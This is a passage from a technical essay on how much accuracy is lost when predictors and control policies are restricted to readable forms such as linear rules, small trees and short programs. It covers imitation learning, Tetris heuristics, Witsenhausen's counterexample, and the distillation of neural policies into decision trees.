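| Type of forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the first four data sets, which have two classes each, the better of the two simpler models comes within 0.04 of XGBoost. The loss reaches 0.10 on forest cover and 0.19 on gestures. The loss from requiring a readable rule may be larger still, since a tree that scores 0.844 on forest cover is probably much too large to read. Sample size alone doesn't explain the differences between data sets, because the income data set has five times as many cases as the gesture data set but a much smaller loss.

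For the car ratings, the size of the gap depends heavily on which simple form an analyst tries. A readable rule with no errors exists, because people wrote the hierarchy of small tables that generated the ratings. Logistic regression scores 0.358 because the ratings depend on combinations of features, which a weighted sum can't capture.

Elhadri and colleagues try to close the gap with a network whose final step is a weighted sum of learned features, many of which they label with short rules. It scores 0.634 on gestures, almost the same as XGBoost, and 0.878 on forest cover. But each forest cover decision uses 115 features on average, and in the spam data, each rule describes only 31% to 56% of the emails that strongly activate its feature. Nobody could check the model's decisions from those rules alone, although Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable.

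### Two reasons the gap can close

Ten models may have tied on the health survey because its columns measure health imprecisely. This noise weakens complicated patterns more than simple ones, and surveying more people doesn't remove it. Too little data can't explain the tie, because most of the models were trained on about 265,000 cases.

Lin and colleagues describe the effect for a true state Z, such as how diseased a person's arteries are, and a measurement X of it. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. Any pattern linking Z to the outcome is a sum of a straight line (degree 1), a U-shape (degree 2), an S-shape (degree 3) and so on. If Hₖ is the pattern of degree k, then:

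E[Hₖ(Z) | X] = rᵏ × Hₖ(X)

Someone who sees only X therefore sees each pattern shrunk by a factor of r^k, and the variance the pattern can explain shrinks by a factor of r^(2k).

| Pattern | Factor at r = 0.5 | Variance left at r = 0.5 | Variance left at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 25% | 81% |
| U-shape | 0.25 | 6.3% | 66% |
| S-shape | 0.125 | 1.6% | 53% |

Suppose the effect of Z is half linear and half U-shaped, measured by variance. With a perfect measurement of Z, a linear rule misses half of the predictable variance. If the measurement correlates with Z at r = 0.5, the linear part still explains 12.5% of the original variance and the U-shaped part 3.1%, so a linear rule misses a fifth of what is still predictable. At r = 0.9, it misses about 45%. Better instruments can therefore increase a readable rule's restriction loss while improving its predictions.

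Measurement noise also shrinks interactions. If an outcome depends on the product of two independent states, each measured with r = 0.5, the observed effect of the product is a quarter of its true size. This quantifies Dawes's observation that noisy measurements blur sharp boundaries. But noise does not make a curved relationship linear. If the true pattern is purely U-shaped, a linear rule predicts nothing at any level of noise.

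The other reason concerns models that move to a new setting, such as a different hospital. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a straight-line part that is the same in both hospitals and a curved part that may differ. A flexible model learns both parts in the old hospital, and a linear model learns only the line. Let G be the variance that the curved part explains in the old hospital, and let A be the fraction of it that carries over, so that A = 1 means the curve is unchanged and A = 0 means it has vanished. Lin and colleagues prove that in the new hospital:

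flexible model's squared error − linear model's squared error = (1 − 2A) × G

If the curve explains 4% of the variance and carries over fully, the flexible model's error is lower than the linear model's by 4% of the variance. If half of the curve carries over, the models tie. If none of it does, the flexible model's error is higher by 4% of the variance. If the curve reverses at half strength, the flexible model's error is higher by 8%. This assumes that both models learned the old hospital's patterns perfectly. Flexible models usually have more estimation error, which favours the linear model. If that extra error equals 1% of the variance, the flexible model has lower total error only when more than 62.5% of the curve carries over.

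The proof shows that a simple model can outperform a flexible one after a change of setting, but not how often this happens. It assumes that the straight-line part stays the same, but a policy change or a new measuring device could easily alter that part too. Lin and colleagues point out that a flexible model trained on several hospitals may learn to ignore curves that don't carry over. In the health survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. AUC changed by no more than 0.002, so one year was too small a change to separate the models. Most benchmarks test on randomly held-out cases from the original setting, so they can't reveal failures caused by a change of setting.

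### When the gap is near zero

An additive model with a few paired terms usually loses only a fraction of a point of AUC when the task is a yes-or-no prediction about people and the columns are meaningful but imprecise. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, limiting the model to one curve per column lowered AUC by 1.7 points, and using a linear formula lowered it by 3.4 points. On the health survey, a linear formula lowered it by about a third of a point. The evidence on scores with about five items comes mostly from predicting recidivism, where the outcome is very noisy. Rudin wrote in 2025 that many noisy problems need more complexity than a linear model, "but not much more."

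The gap is large when the columns almost determine the answer, when they matter mainly in combination, or when the checkable model's size limit is tight compared with the number of patterns in the data. Gesture recognition and forest cover seem to fit this description. More data widens the gap only if the measurements are precise enough to reveal further patterns.

Nobody can verify the Rashomon conditions in advance, so the practical way to measure the gap is to fit both kinds of model and compare them, ideally in a setting that neither was trained on. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having.

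## Why sequential control can differ from prediction

A driving policy that steers badly on one bend enters the next from a worse position, possibly one absent from its training data, whereas an incorrect screening score for one patient doesn't affect who the next patient is. A small difference in accuracy can therefore become a large difference in return. But a policy, unlike a one-off prediction, can also observe the result of an error and correct it. When such correction is possible, a crude rule may do almost as well as the best policy.

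### How mistakes compound

Distillation runs into trouble when the small model trains only on situations that the large one meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a learner disagrees with the expert it copies in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Then:

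learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every step. Over T steps, the expected loss from mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε.

Some tasks come close to this worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence task in which each answer depends on the one before. After one mistake, the learner's answers stay wrong until another mistake cancels it. The table applies the paper's formula to a learner that errs once in a thousand steps, and compares the result with those for separate predictions and for a task in which any mistake is fatal.

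| Steps | Expected mistakes, separate predictions | Expected mistakes, chained answers | Episodes that survive if any mistake is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 0.005% |

The last column is (1 − ε)ᵀ. If any mistake is fatal, a rule that is right on 99.9% of steps completes 37% of thousand-step episodes, and one that is right on 99.8% completes only 14%. On the tabular benchmarks, that difference of a tenth of a percentage point would have counted as a tie. To complete 99% of thousand-step episodes, a policy can make only about one fatal mistake in 100,000 steps.

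In most tasks, few mistakes are fatal, and a learner can often differ from the expert without harm. For example, a car can pass a parked van at many slightly different distances. The share of actions that match the expert's is therefore a poor guide to return, because a learner can match few actions and still do well, or match nearly all of them and fail through one serious mistake.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make compounding worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner's error in copying an expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable and the expert acts smoothly. The proof covers learners that are smooth and use only a simple kind of randomness, and several more complex kinds of policy reduced the problem in the paper's examples. The theorem doesn't show that short rules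 in general copy badly, because a short decision tree isn't smooth if its output jumps at each split. If the system is unstable, no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential growth in error.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to train the learner on the situations that it gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

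1. Let the expert act, record each situation and the expert's action, and train a policy on the record.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert for the right action in every situation the policy reaches.
3. Add these answers to the record and train a new policy on all of it.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and keep the policy that tests best.

With enough rounds and enough data in each, the guarantee becomes:

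learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest average error any policy of the permitted form can achieve on the situations collected over all rounds, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. If the expert can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is then at most about 5 plus the constant, whereas the older bound allows 1,000.

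If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one. DAgger can teach a policy to recover from a mistake only when recovery is possible, as it is after a skid but not after driving off a cliff.

The permitted form affects the guarantee through the error ε_N. DAgger can close the part of the search gap caused by training on the wrong situations, but not the representation gap. If the best eight-leaf tree disagrees with the expert 5% of the time and u is 5, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 250 over 1,000 steps, although the true loss may be far smaller if most of the disagreements are harmless.

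DAgger also helps a small tree use its leaves well. On the 144-cell frozen lake, for example, it could have kept the imitating tree from using leaves for places its own walker never reached. However, the proof assumes a training loss with a single minimum that an algorithm can reliably approach. Linear rules fit this assumption better than decision trees, which are hard to train well. DAgger also needs an expert that can supply an action for any situation. A trained network can do this easily, but a human driver may struggle to say how far to turn the wheel without feeling the car respond.

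### How feedback corrects errors

Feedback is the main reason u is often small. Suppose a deviation x from a target grows by 10% per step if nobody acts, and an action a makes the next deviation 1.1x + a. If a controller fixes all its actions in advance and one of them is off by 0.1, the deviation reaches about 1,400 after 100 further steps. A controller that observes x at each step and sets a = −0.7x reduces the deviation to 40% of its size in one step. Even if every action is off by 0.1, the deviation these errors cause never exceeds 0.17.

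The controller responds to a deviation in the same way whether a gust of wind, a worn tyre or its own earlier mistake caused it, so it can do well with a rule that describes none of these causes.

In this example, the linear rule is also the best rule of any kind if the cost of each step is x² + a². Engineers call such problems linear-quadratic, because the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, while the cost is quadratic. Suppose the future cost from a deviation x is px² for some number p. The controller then chooses a to minimise

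x² + a² + p(1.1x + a)²

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = −1.1p ÷ (1 + p) × x, which is a fixed multiple of x. Substituting this into the formula gives another multiple of x², so the same argument applies to every earlier step. Over a long episode, p settles at about 1.77 and the best action at −0.70x. Random disturbances that average zero raise the expected cost by an amount the controller can't influence, so they don't change the rule. With many variables, by the same argument, each best action is a weighted sum of the deviations. A linear rule therefore has a representation gap of exactly zero.

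The weights don't have to be exact either. The table shows how the total cost changes with the strength of the correction.

| Correction per unit of deviation | Deviation left after one step | Total cost compared with the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 90% | 3.1 times as high |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% higher |
| 0.6 | 50% | 2% higher |
| 0.7 | 40% | lowest |
| 0.8 | 30% | 2% higher |
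| 0.9 | 20% | 6% higher |

This is a version of the flat maximum that Dawes described for prediction. Near the best value, an error of 0.1 in the weight worsens performance by about 2%. Far from that value, performance worsens much more steeply than in prediction. A weight that is too small leaves the system unstable, and a weight with the wrong sign makes the deviation grow by 80% at each step.

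Real machines are only approximately linear, usually near the conditions they were designed for. Their actions also have limits, such as an engine's maximum thrust. With such limits, the best rule consists of several linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow quickly as the problem gets larger.

### Why two thresholds can run a warehouse

Some problems that are not linear-quadratic also have very short optimal rules. One example is restocking a shop that checks its stock every week and pays a fixed charge for each delivery, however large. Ordering every week wastes money on deliveries, and ordering rarely means either storing a lot or running out.

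Suppose the best level of stock after a delivery is 60 units, and starting the week with y units instead raises expected future costs by (y − 60)² ÷ 10 pounds. If a delivery costs £90, restocking to 60 saves the shop more than that only when stock is below 30 units. The best policy is therefore to order enough to reach 60 when stock is below 30, and otherwise to order nothing.

The two thresholds are enough because the cost curve is U-shaped, so the saving from a delivery keeps growing as stock falls. The fixed charge can put ripples in the curve when the shop plans many weeks ahead, but the economist Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions about costs, they are never deep enough to require a third threshold. The rule keeps this form even when demand is highly random.

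One of the assumptions is that customers wait if the shop runs out. If they go elsewhere and deliveries take several weeks, the best order depends on how many units are due to arrive in each of those weeks. A shop could still order using two thresholds, but it would do worse than with the best policy.

### When linear rules fail

Linear-quadratic control also depends on an assumption about who knows what. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen found a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise in which the best linear rule is far from optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe it as a task for two controllers:

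1. An object starts at a random position with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The early controller sees the position exactly and may move the object, at a cost of k² times the squared distance of the move.
3. The late controller sees the new position with random noise of standard deviation 1, and moves the object for free.
4. The pair also pay the square of the object's final distance from zero.

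The early controller has good information but is penalized for moving, while the late one can move without penalty but has poor information. In the classic version, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the lowest possible total penalty is about 0.96 if both controllers must use linear rules.

A simple nonlinear rule incurs less than half the penalty. The early controller moves the object to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 otherwise, which adds a penalty of about 0.40 on average. This move acts as a signal to the late controller, whose poor sensor then only has to distinguish +5 from −5. With noise of 1, the late controller almost never gets this wrong, so the final distance adds almost nothing to the penalty.

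In related versions of the problem, including one with bounded noise, rounding rules of this kind can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor, and they stay within a constant factor of optimal (Grover and Sahai, 2010, *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*).

Lu and Li worked out exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is 0.5 or less, they always are. At σ = 5, they are optimal only if k is at least 1.98, about ten times its value in the classic version. Below that boundary, the optimal policy is so irregular that no formula with finitely many pieces, each built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, can express it. Lu and Li do not claim that such formulas must perform noticeably worse, and a policy that can be stated in one sentence may still capture most of the benefit.

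The counterexample is therefore evidence against linear rules, not against readable rules in general. It applies when one controller's action affects what a later controller sees, and the later one doesn't know what the first one knew. Lu and Li cite a theorem by Ho and Chu showing that linear rules are optimal again if the later controller does have that information. A single policy without memory can face a similar problem, because it can't recall what it saw at earlier steps. A short memory may then help it more than a more complicated formula would.

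### Simple worlds with complicated policies

Even a single controller that sees everything may need a complicated policy in a simple world. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example in which the state s is one number between 0 and 1. There are two actions:

- Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part.
- Action 1 does the same but also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

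The policy earns a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, minus a small fee if it chooses action 1.

The solution is easiest to see in binary. Doubling shifts all the digits of s one place to the left, and the policy earns a reward when the leading digit is 1. Ignoring carries, action 1 flips the digit that arrives in place H. Suppose H is 4 and s is 0.01100. Action 0 produces 0.1100, and action 1 produces 0.1101. The extra 1 reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward. If s were 0.01101, action 0 would already produce 0.1101, so the fee for action 1 would be wasted. The best policy therefore chooses action 1 whenever digit H + 1 of s is 0.

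As s rises from 0 to 1, that digit switches so often that the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ separate pieces. That is 32 pieces if H is 4, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ if γ is 0.99, which makes H 100. A decision tree that compares s with thresholds needs at least one leaf per piece. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that achieves only 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

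But the policy also fits in one line of code that reads a single binary digit. Although the representation gap is enormous for a tree, it is zero for a short program if the programming language can read digits. Restricting a policy to "readable rules" can therefore lose anywhere from none to almost all of its capability, depending on which operations the rules may use.

Neural networks of fixed depth and moderate size also fail on this task, and standard training algorithms did not reach the best return. A tree may therefore perform almost as well as such a network. Both perform worse than a planner, which uses the simple description of the world to work out each action's consequences before choosing. Each extra step of planning can roughly double the number of pieces in the resulting policy. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument for making the world model readable instead of the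 policy.

It is less clear how often real tasks resemble this one. Dong and colleagues suspect that many do, and they found policies of similar complexity in some randomly generated worlds. But with H at 100, the policy needs the state to about 30 decimal places. No sensor is that precise, and even slight noise would obscure the digit that matters, whether or not the policy is readable. Imprecise measurement removes the finest patterns first, as noise does in tabular data.

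Conversely, Dong and colleagues point out that a world may be very complicated in ways that do not affect the reward. For example, a thermostat works well even when the people in the room are unpredictable.

### Mazes and the meaning of a small tree

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that every task in one broad family of control tasks has an optimal policy that fits a shallow decision tree. The tasks are mazes in which a walker moves one unit at a time through a d-dimensional space with k box-shaped obstacles, trying to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Each test in the tree may compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. The tree's depth is O(log k + 2ᵈ).

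The construction in two dimensions has four steps:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into straight lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Treat the points where the lines cross as stops, and calculate the shortest route from every stop to the goal.
3. Build the upper part of the tree to find the walker's cell, by repeatedly halving the range of possible lines in each direction.
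4. Build the lower part to compare the cell's four corners. For each corner, add the distance from the walker to the distance from there to the goal, and head for the corner with the lowest total.

The proof shows that the shortest route through corners is no longer than the shortest route of any kind. Inside a free cell, the walker can move in any direction without hitting anything, so it can reorder its steps to pass through a corner without making the route longer. As with the Rashomon set, the task has many equally good policies, and the construction produces one with a simple structure.

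The result is less helpful to someone who wants to read the policy, because Mansour and colleagues measure complexity only by depth, the number of tests behind one decision. With 100 obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 201 lines in each direction. Each decision then takes about 8 tests to find the column, 8 to find the row and 3 to choose a corner, or 19 in total. A person could follow those in a few minutes. But the lines create about 40,000 cells, and each free cell needs at least one leaf of its own, so nobody would read the whole tree.

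A reader following a decision also has to trust some of the numbers. The tests at the bottom of the tree contain the distance from each corner to the goal, and the reader would have to solve part of the maze to check a distance such as 347. A program could check all the distances quickly by comparing each corner with its neighbours, so formal verification suits this tree better than reading does.

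The term 2ᵈ also limits the theorem to few dimensions, since a cell has 8 corners in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The policy stays optimal under noise that gives each move a fixed chance of leaving the walker where it is, but the theorem doesn't cover ice on which the walker may slide sideways into a hole.

### Why most decisions in Tetris are easy

Tetris has about 7 × 2²⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to examine, but good policies for it can be very short. In Tetris, pieces of different shapes fall one at a time onto a grid, and each completed row disappears. Algorta and Şimşek (2017), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, describe a rule that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average player, tuned by hand. It gives each possible placement of the falling piece a score:

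−4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

A hole is a covered empty square, a well is a narrow gap, and a transition is a change between full and empty squares along a row or column. The eroded-cells term rewards completed rows. Five of the six weights are 1 or −1. The rule cleared 660,000 rows per game on average and was the best artificial player until 2008.

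Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, explain why such crude weights work. They used two kinds of dominance to work out how many placements a player could rule out without knowing the weights of a strong linear rule.

One placement simply dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. To check this, a player needs only the sign of each weight. Cumulative dominance also requires the order of the weights, from the most to the least important. The player goes down the list and keeps a running total of one placement's advantages over the other. If the total is never negative and is positive at least once, that placement cumulatively dominates. An invented example with three features, in order of importance, shows the difference:

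| Placement | Holes | Transitions | Landing height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Lower values are better in every column. A simply dominates B but not C, because C lands lower. A does cumulatively dominate C, because the running total of its advantage over C is 0, then 1, then 0. The difference between their scores is the weight on transitions minus the weight on height, so A beats C whenever transitions have more weight than height, as they do with weights of 4, 2 and 1 or 100, 99 and 1.

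The median number of possible placements in Tetris is 17. Removing the simply dominated ones leaves a median of 3, and removing the cumulatively dominated ones leaves a median of 1. So in a typical position, every linear rule with the right signs and the right order of weights makes the same choice.

This insensitivity is stronger than the flat maximum in prediction, because different weights lead to the same action, not just similar accuracy. Equal weights also lead to the same action as the full rule whenever cumulative dominance holds, except when they produce a tie.

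Dominance is common in one-off choices too. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) examined pairs of objects in 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport. On average, simple dominance settled 25% of the comparisons and cumulative dominance 58%. When Şimşek converted every numerical column to yes-or-no values, the figures rose to 51% and 87%.

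Learning algorithms can take advantage of this. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, gave an algorithm the correct signs and made it favour equal weights until the data supported different ones. On a half-height grid, it cleared more than 1,000 rows per game on average after learning from only three decisions. In a follow-up, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), the algorithm had to find the signs itself. It counted how often each feature was higher or lower for the chosen placement than for the others, and estimated the sizes of the weights only after settling all the signs. It learned faster than algorithms that estimated signs and sizes together, and soon performed nearly as well as one given the signs from the start.

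A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the 2016 paper, raised the fair concern that the result shows only that control is easy with well-designed features. In their reply, Şimşek and her co-authors accept that simple dominance is very unlikely if the features are independent. With eight independent features, each equally likely to favour either placement, one placement would dominate the other in less than 1% of pairs. Good Tetris features tend to favour the same placement, because an untidy placement usually creates holes, transitions and height together.

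The game's history also shows how much the features matter. An early linear player that used only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, cleared about 30 rows on a slightly smaller grid. As of 2017, reported attempts to learn from the raw squares had cleared at most a few hundred rows.

Dominance also doesn't measure the restriction loss, because it compares linear rules only with one another. Algorta and Şimşek report that expert players without time pressure could do far better than any existing program. They also doubt that a linear rule is best when the game gives extra points for clearing four rows at once, because a player then has to prepare a deep gap and wait for the right piece. Dellacherie's rule penalises such gaps, which are called wells.

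### Which tasks should lose little or much

| Task feature | Small loss likely | Large loss likely |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one wrong action | Later actions can undo it within a few steps | It ends the episode or leads somewhere with no way back |
| Length of the episode | Short, or long with frequent chances to recover | Long, with a risk of fatal error at every step |
| Dynamics and costs | Roughly linear dynamics with smooth, bowl-shaped costs | Tiny differences in the state call for opposite actions, and sensors can detect them |
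| Information | The policy sees or remembers everything relevant | Several controllers, or a policy without memory, must pass information through their actions |
| Inputs | A few meaningful features that usually agree and have known signs | Raw pixels, or features that matter mainly in combination |
| Number of regions that need their own action | A handful, as with two stock thresholds | Thousands, as in a maze with 100 obstacles |
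| Operations the form allows | They match the structure of the task | They can only approximate it piece by piece |
| Training | The policy learns from situations it reaches itself | It only copies an expert's recorded actions |

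## Losses measured when neural policies are replaced by linear rules, trees and programs

Researchers usually measure the restriction loss in control by training a neural network, producing a readable policy for the same task and comparing their returns. The readable policy often matches the network on simple simulated tasks but usually falls short on walking robots and video games. In those harder cases, it is often unclear how much of the loss comes from the readable form and how much from a poor search for a policy of that form.

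### Copying a network with VIPER

The best-known method for turning a network into a decision tree is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action in every state the learner reaches. DAgger weights all disagreements with the expert equally, but VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

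The expert must be a network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Let V(s) be the estimate for the best action. In the version that Kohler and colleagues used in their 2025 evaluation, the method has five steps:

1. Let the network act, and record each state it visits and the action it chooses.
2. Give each state a weight of V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference in value between the best and worst actions there.
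3. Fit a tree to the records, counting each mistake in proportion to the state's weight.
4. Let the tree act, and add every state it reaches to the records, with the network's choice of action and the weight.
5. Repeat the last two steps a set number of times.

Each state is weighted by the difference in value between its best and worst actions. If a car is beside a cliff, where steering away is worth 90 and steering over the edge is worth 0, the weight is 90. On an open road, where the best action is worth 90 and the worst 88, the weight is 2. One mistake by the cliff therefore counts as much as 45 on the road, so if a tree has few leaves, they will go to the states where a mistake loses the most value.

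VIPER's weights are crude because they depend only on the values of the best and worst actions. If three actions are worth 90, 89 and 0, the state has a weight of 90 even if the tree only confuses the two good ones. VIPER also needs a finite list of actions, which rules out most robot controllers. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that for small trees VIPER did about as well as a simpler method without weights. They also point out that VIPER's own trees had around 1,000 nodes, a size better suited to formal verification than to reading.

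### Early programs and linear policies

Abhinav Verma and colleagues published an early method for learning programmatic policies in 2018 and tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. According to *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025), the programs use "if" statements to switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that respond to the current error, its accumulation over time and its latest change. One example program aims for an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

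The method first trains a neural network to drive. It then generates many program structures, tunes the numbers in each so that the program imitates the network, and picks the program with the highest return. Finally, it tries small changes to that program. The programs' laps took 13% longer than the network's on an easy training track and 45% longer on a hard one.

Also in 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht showed that linear policies can control simulated walking robots. Their method, which needs no neural network, picks a small random change to the weights, tests the policy with the change added and then subtracted, and moves the weights towards whichever version scored higher. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot with 17 inputs and 6 motors, a linear policy has only 102 weights. The method needed about as much practice as the best network-training methods of the time.

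A person can calculate any action of such a policy by hand but can learn little from its 102 weights about how the robot will walk. The result also shows that a network's success on a task is weak evidence that the task needs a network.

### About 40,000 distilled policies

Kohler and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of distillation in control. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of smaller policy: a linear rule, decision trees of five sizes, five sizes of tree whose tests use weighted sums, and four very small networks. Repeating this with different algorithms and amounts of data produced about 35,000 policies for classic control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari policies received a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, which makes the games much easier for a readable rule to play.

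On classic control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched the network. On the robots and Atari games, they did worse than the network on average, even with the best distillation algorithm. Simply copying the network's recorded actions did worse than DAgger on classic control and the robots, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. On Atari, the weighted version of DAgger did best.

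No kind of policy was best in every environment. Small networks tended to earn the highest returns on classic control tasks, and trees tended to on Atari games. Some fairly readable policies scored high enough to count as solving Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions.

Kohler and colleagues then compared returns with their two measures of readability, the time taken to compute one action and the length of the program. By either measure, a small network gave the best combination of return and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. The least readable policies failed on Pong, perhaps because they were more prone to overfitting than simpler ones.

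They also tested which features of a task predict how readable its good policies are. The number of inputs was by far the best predictor of computing time, partly because a linear rule with 180 inputs needs more multiplications than one with 20, even if the task is no harder.

The failure on Seaquest is only weak evidence that trees cannot represent a good policy for the game. Kohler and colleagues trained few Atari policies, grew their trees one split at a time and used at most 100,000 recorded steps for each. A better search might find a tree that solves the game.

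### What a pass mark hides

Whether a policy "solves" a task also depends on the pass mark. The table compares the pass marks Kohler and colleagues used with the returns Ringer and Tokic report for networks and for trees distilled from them.

| Task | Network | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 | −100 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 | 490 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 300 |
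| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The HalfCheetah tree easily reaches its passing score despite earning 44% less reward than the network. The CartPole tree earns only 2% less but narrowly fails. Kohler and colleagues lowered the passing scores for some of the robots because they found the usual ones too strict. They lowered the score for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the available networks reached only 2,200.

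Few people would read a tree with 1,024 leaves, so Ringer and Tokic also removed branches step by step, undoing any cut that reduced the return too much. On a version of Lunar Lander with adjustable engine power, the network scored 262 and the full tree scored 236. After pruning, a tree with 126 leaves scored 164, but one with 32 leaves scored 206.

The best tree with up to 126 leaves must score at least as high as any tree with 32. Unless the larger tree scored lower by chance in the test flights, its search gap is therefore at least 42 points. Even the 32-leaf tree was unreliable, since its scores had a standard deviation of 91 and the pass mark is 200.

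### Training trees without a network to copy

A tree that imitates a network is trying to match its actions, which is different from earning a high return. Several newer methods train the tree on the return itself. One is DTPO, which Vos and Verwer introduced in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and chooses every action with equal probability.
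2. Let the tree act for 10,000 steps, and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. Raise the target probabilities of the actions that did well and lower those of the others.
4. Fit a completely new tree to these target probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat the last three steps 1,500 times, testing versions in which each leaf always takes its most likely action, and return the best of these.

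DTPO uses a neural network to estimate how well each action turned out, but the finished policy doesn't need it. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. They also trained DQN networks, which estimate Q and serve as VIPER's teachers, and PPO networks, which adjust action probabilities directly. The table shows average returns for six of the tasks.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
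|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole, starting with the pole hanging down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two possible torques | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Frozen Lake, 144 cells | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The better tree matched or beat the better network on 6 of the 17 tasks. The loss was small on most of the others, but clear on noughts and crosses and on the harder version of CartPole. A tree needed 64 to 128 leaves for a near-optimal return on that version, compared with four on ordinary CartPole.

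DTPO and VIPER produce trees of the same form under the same size limit, so the large differences between their scores come from how they search for a tree. On Pendulum, DTPO scored 479 points below the best network, while VIPER scored only 58 below it. Someone who had tried only DTPO might have concluded that small trees can't balance a pendulum. VIPER failed in the tiger game because the teacher it imitated also failed there.

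Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains a tree much as one trains a network. A tree's tests are all-or-nothing, so a tiny change to a threshold usually changes no actions, and the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust it. SYMPOL therefore uses the true tree to choose actions but calculates each adjustment as if the tests were gradual. It also collects more and more experience between updates, because changing a test near the top can affect every decision below it. The trees have about 50 nodes on average after pruning.

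| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Tree distilled from the network, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Mountain Car, adjustable power | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum, adjustable torque | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

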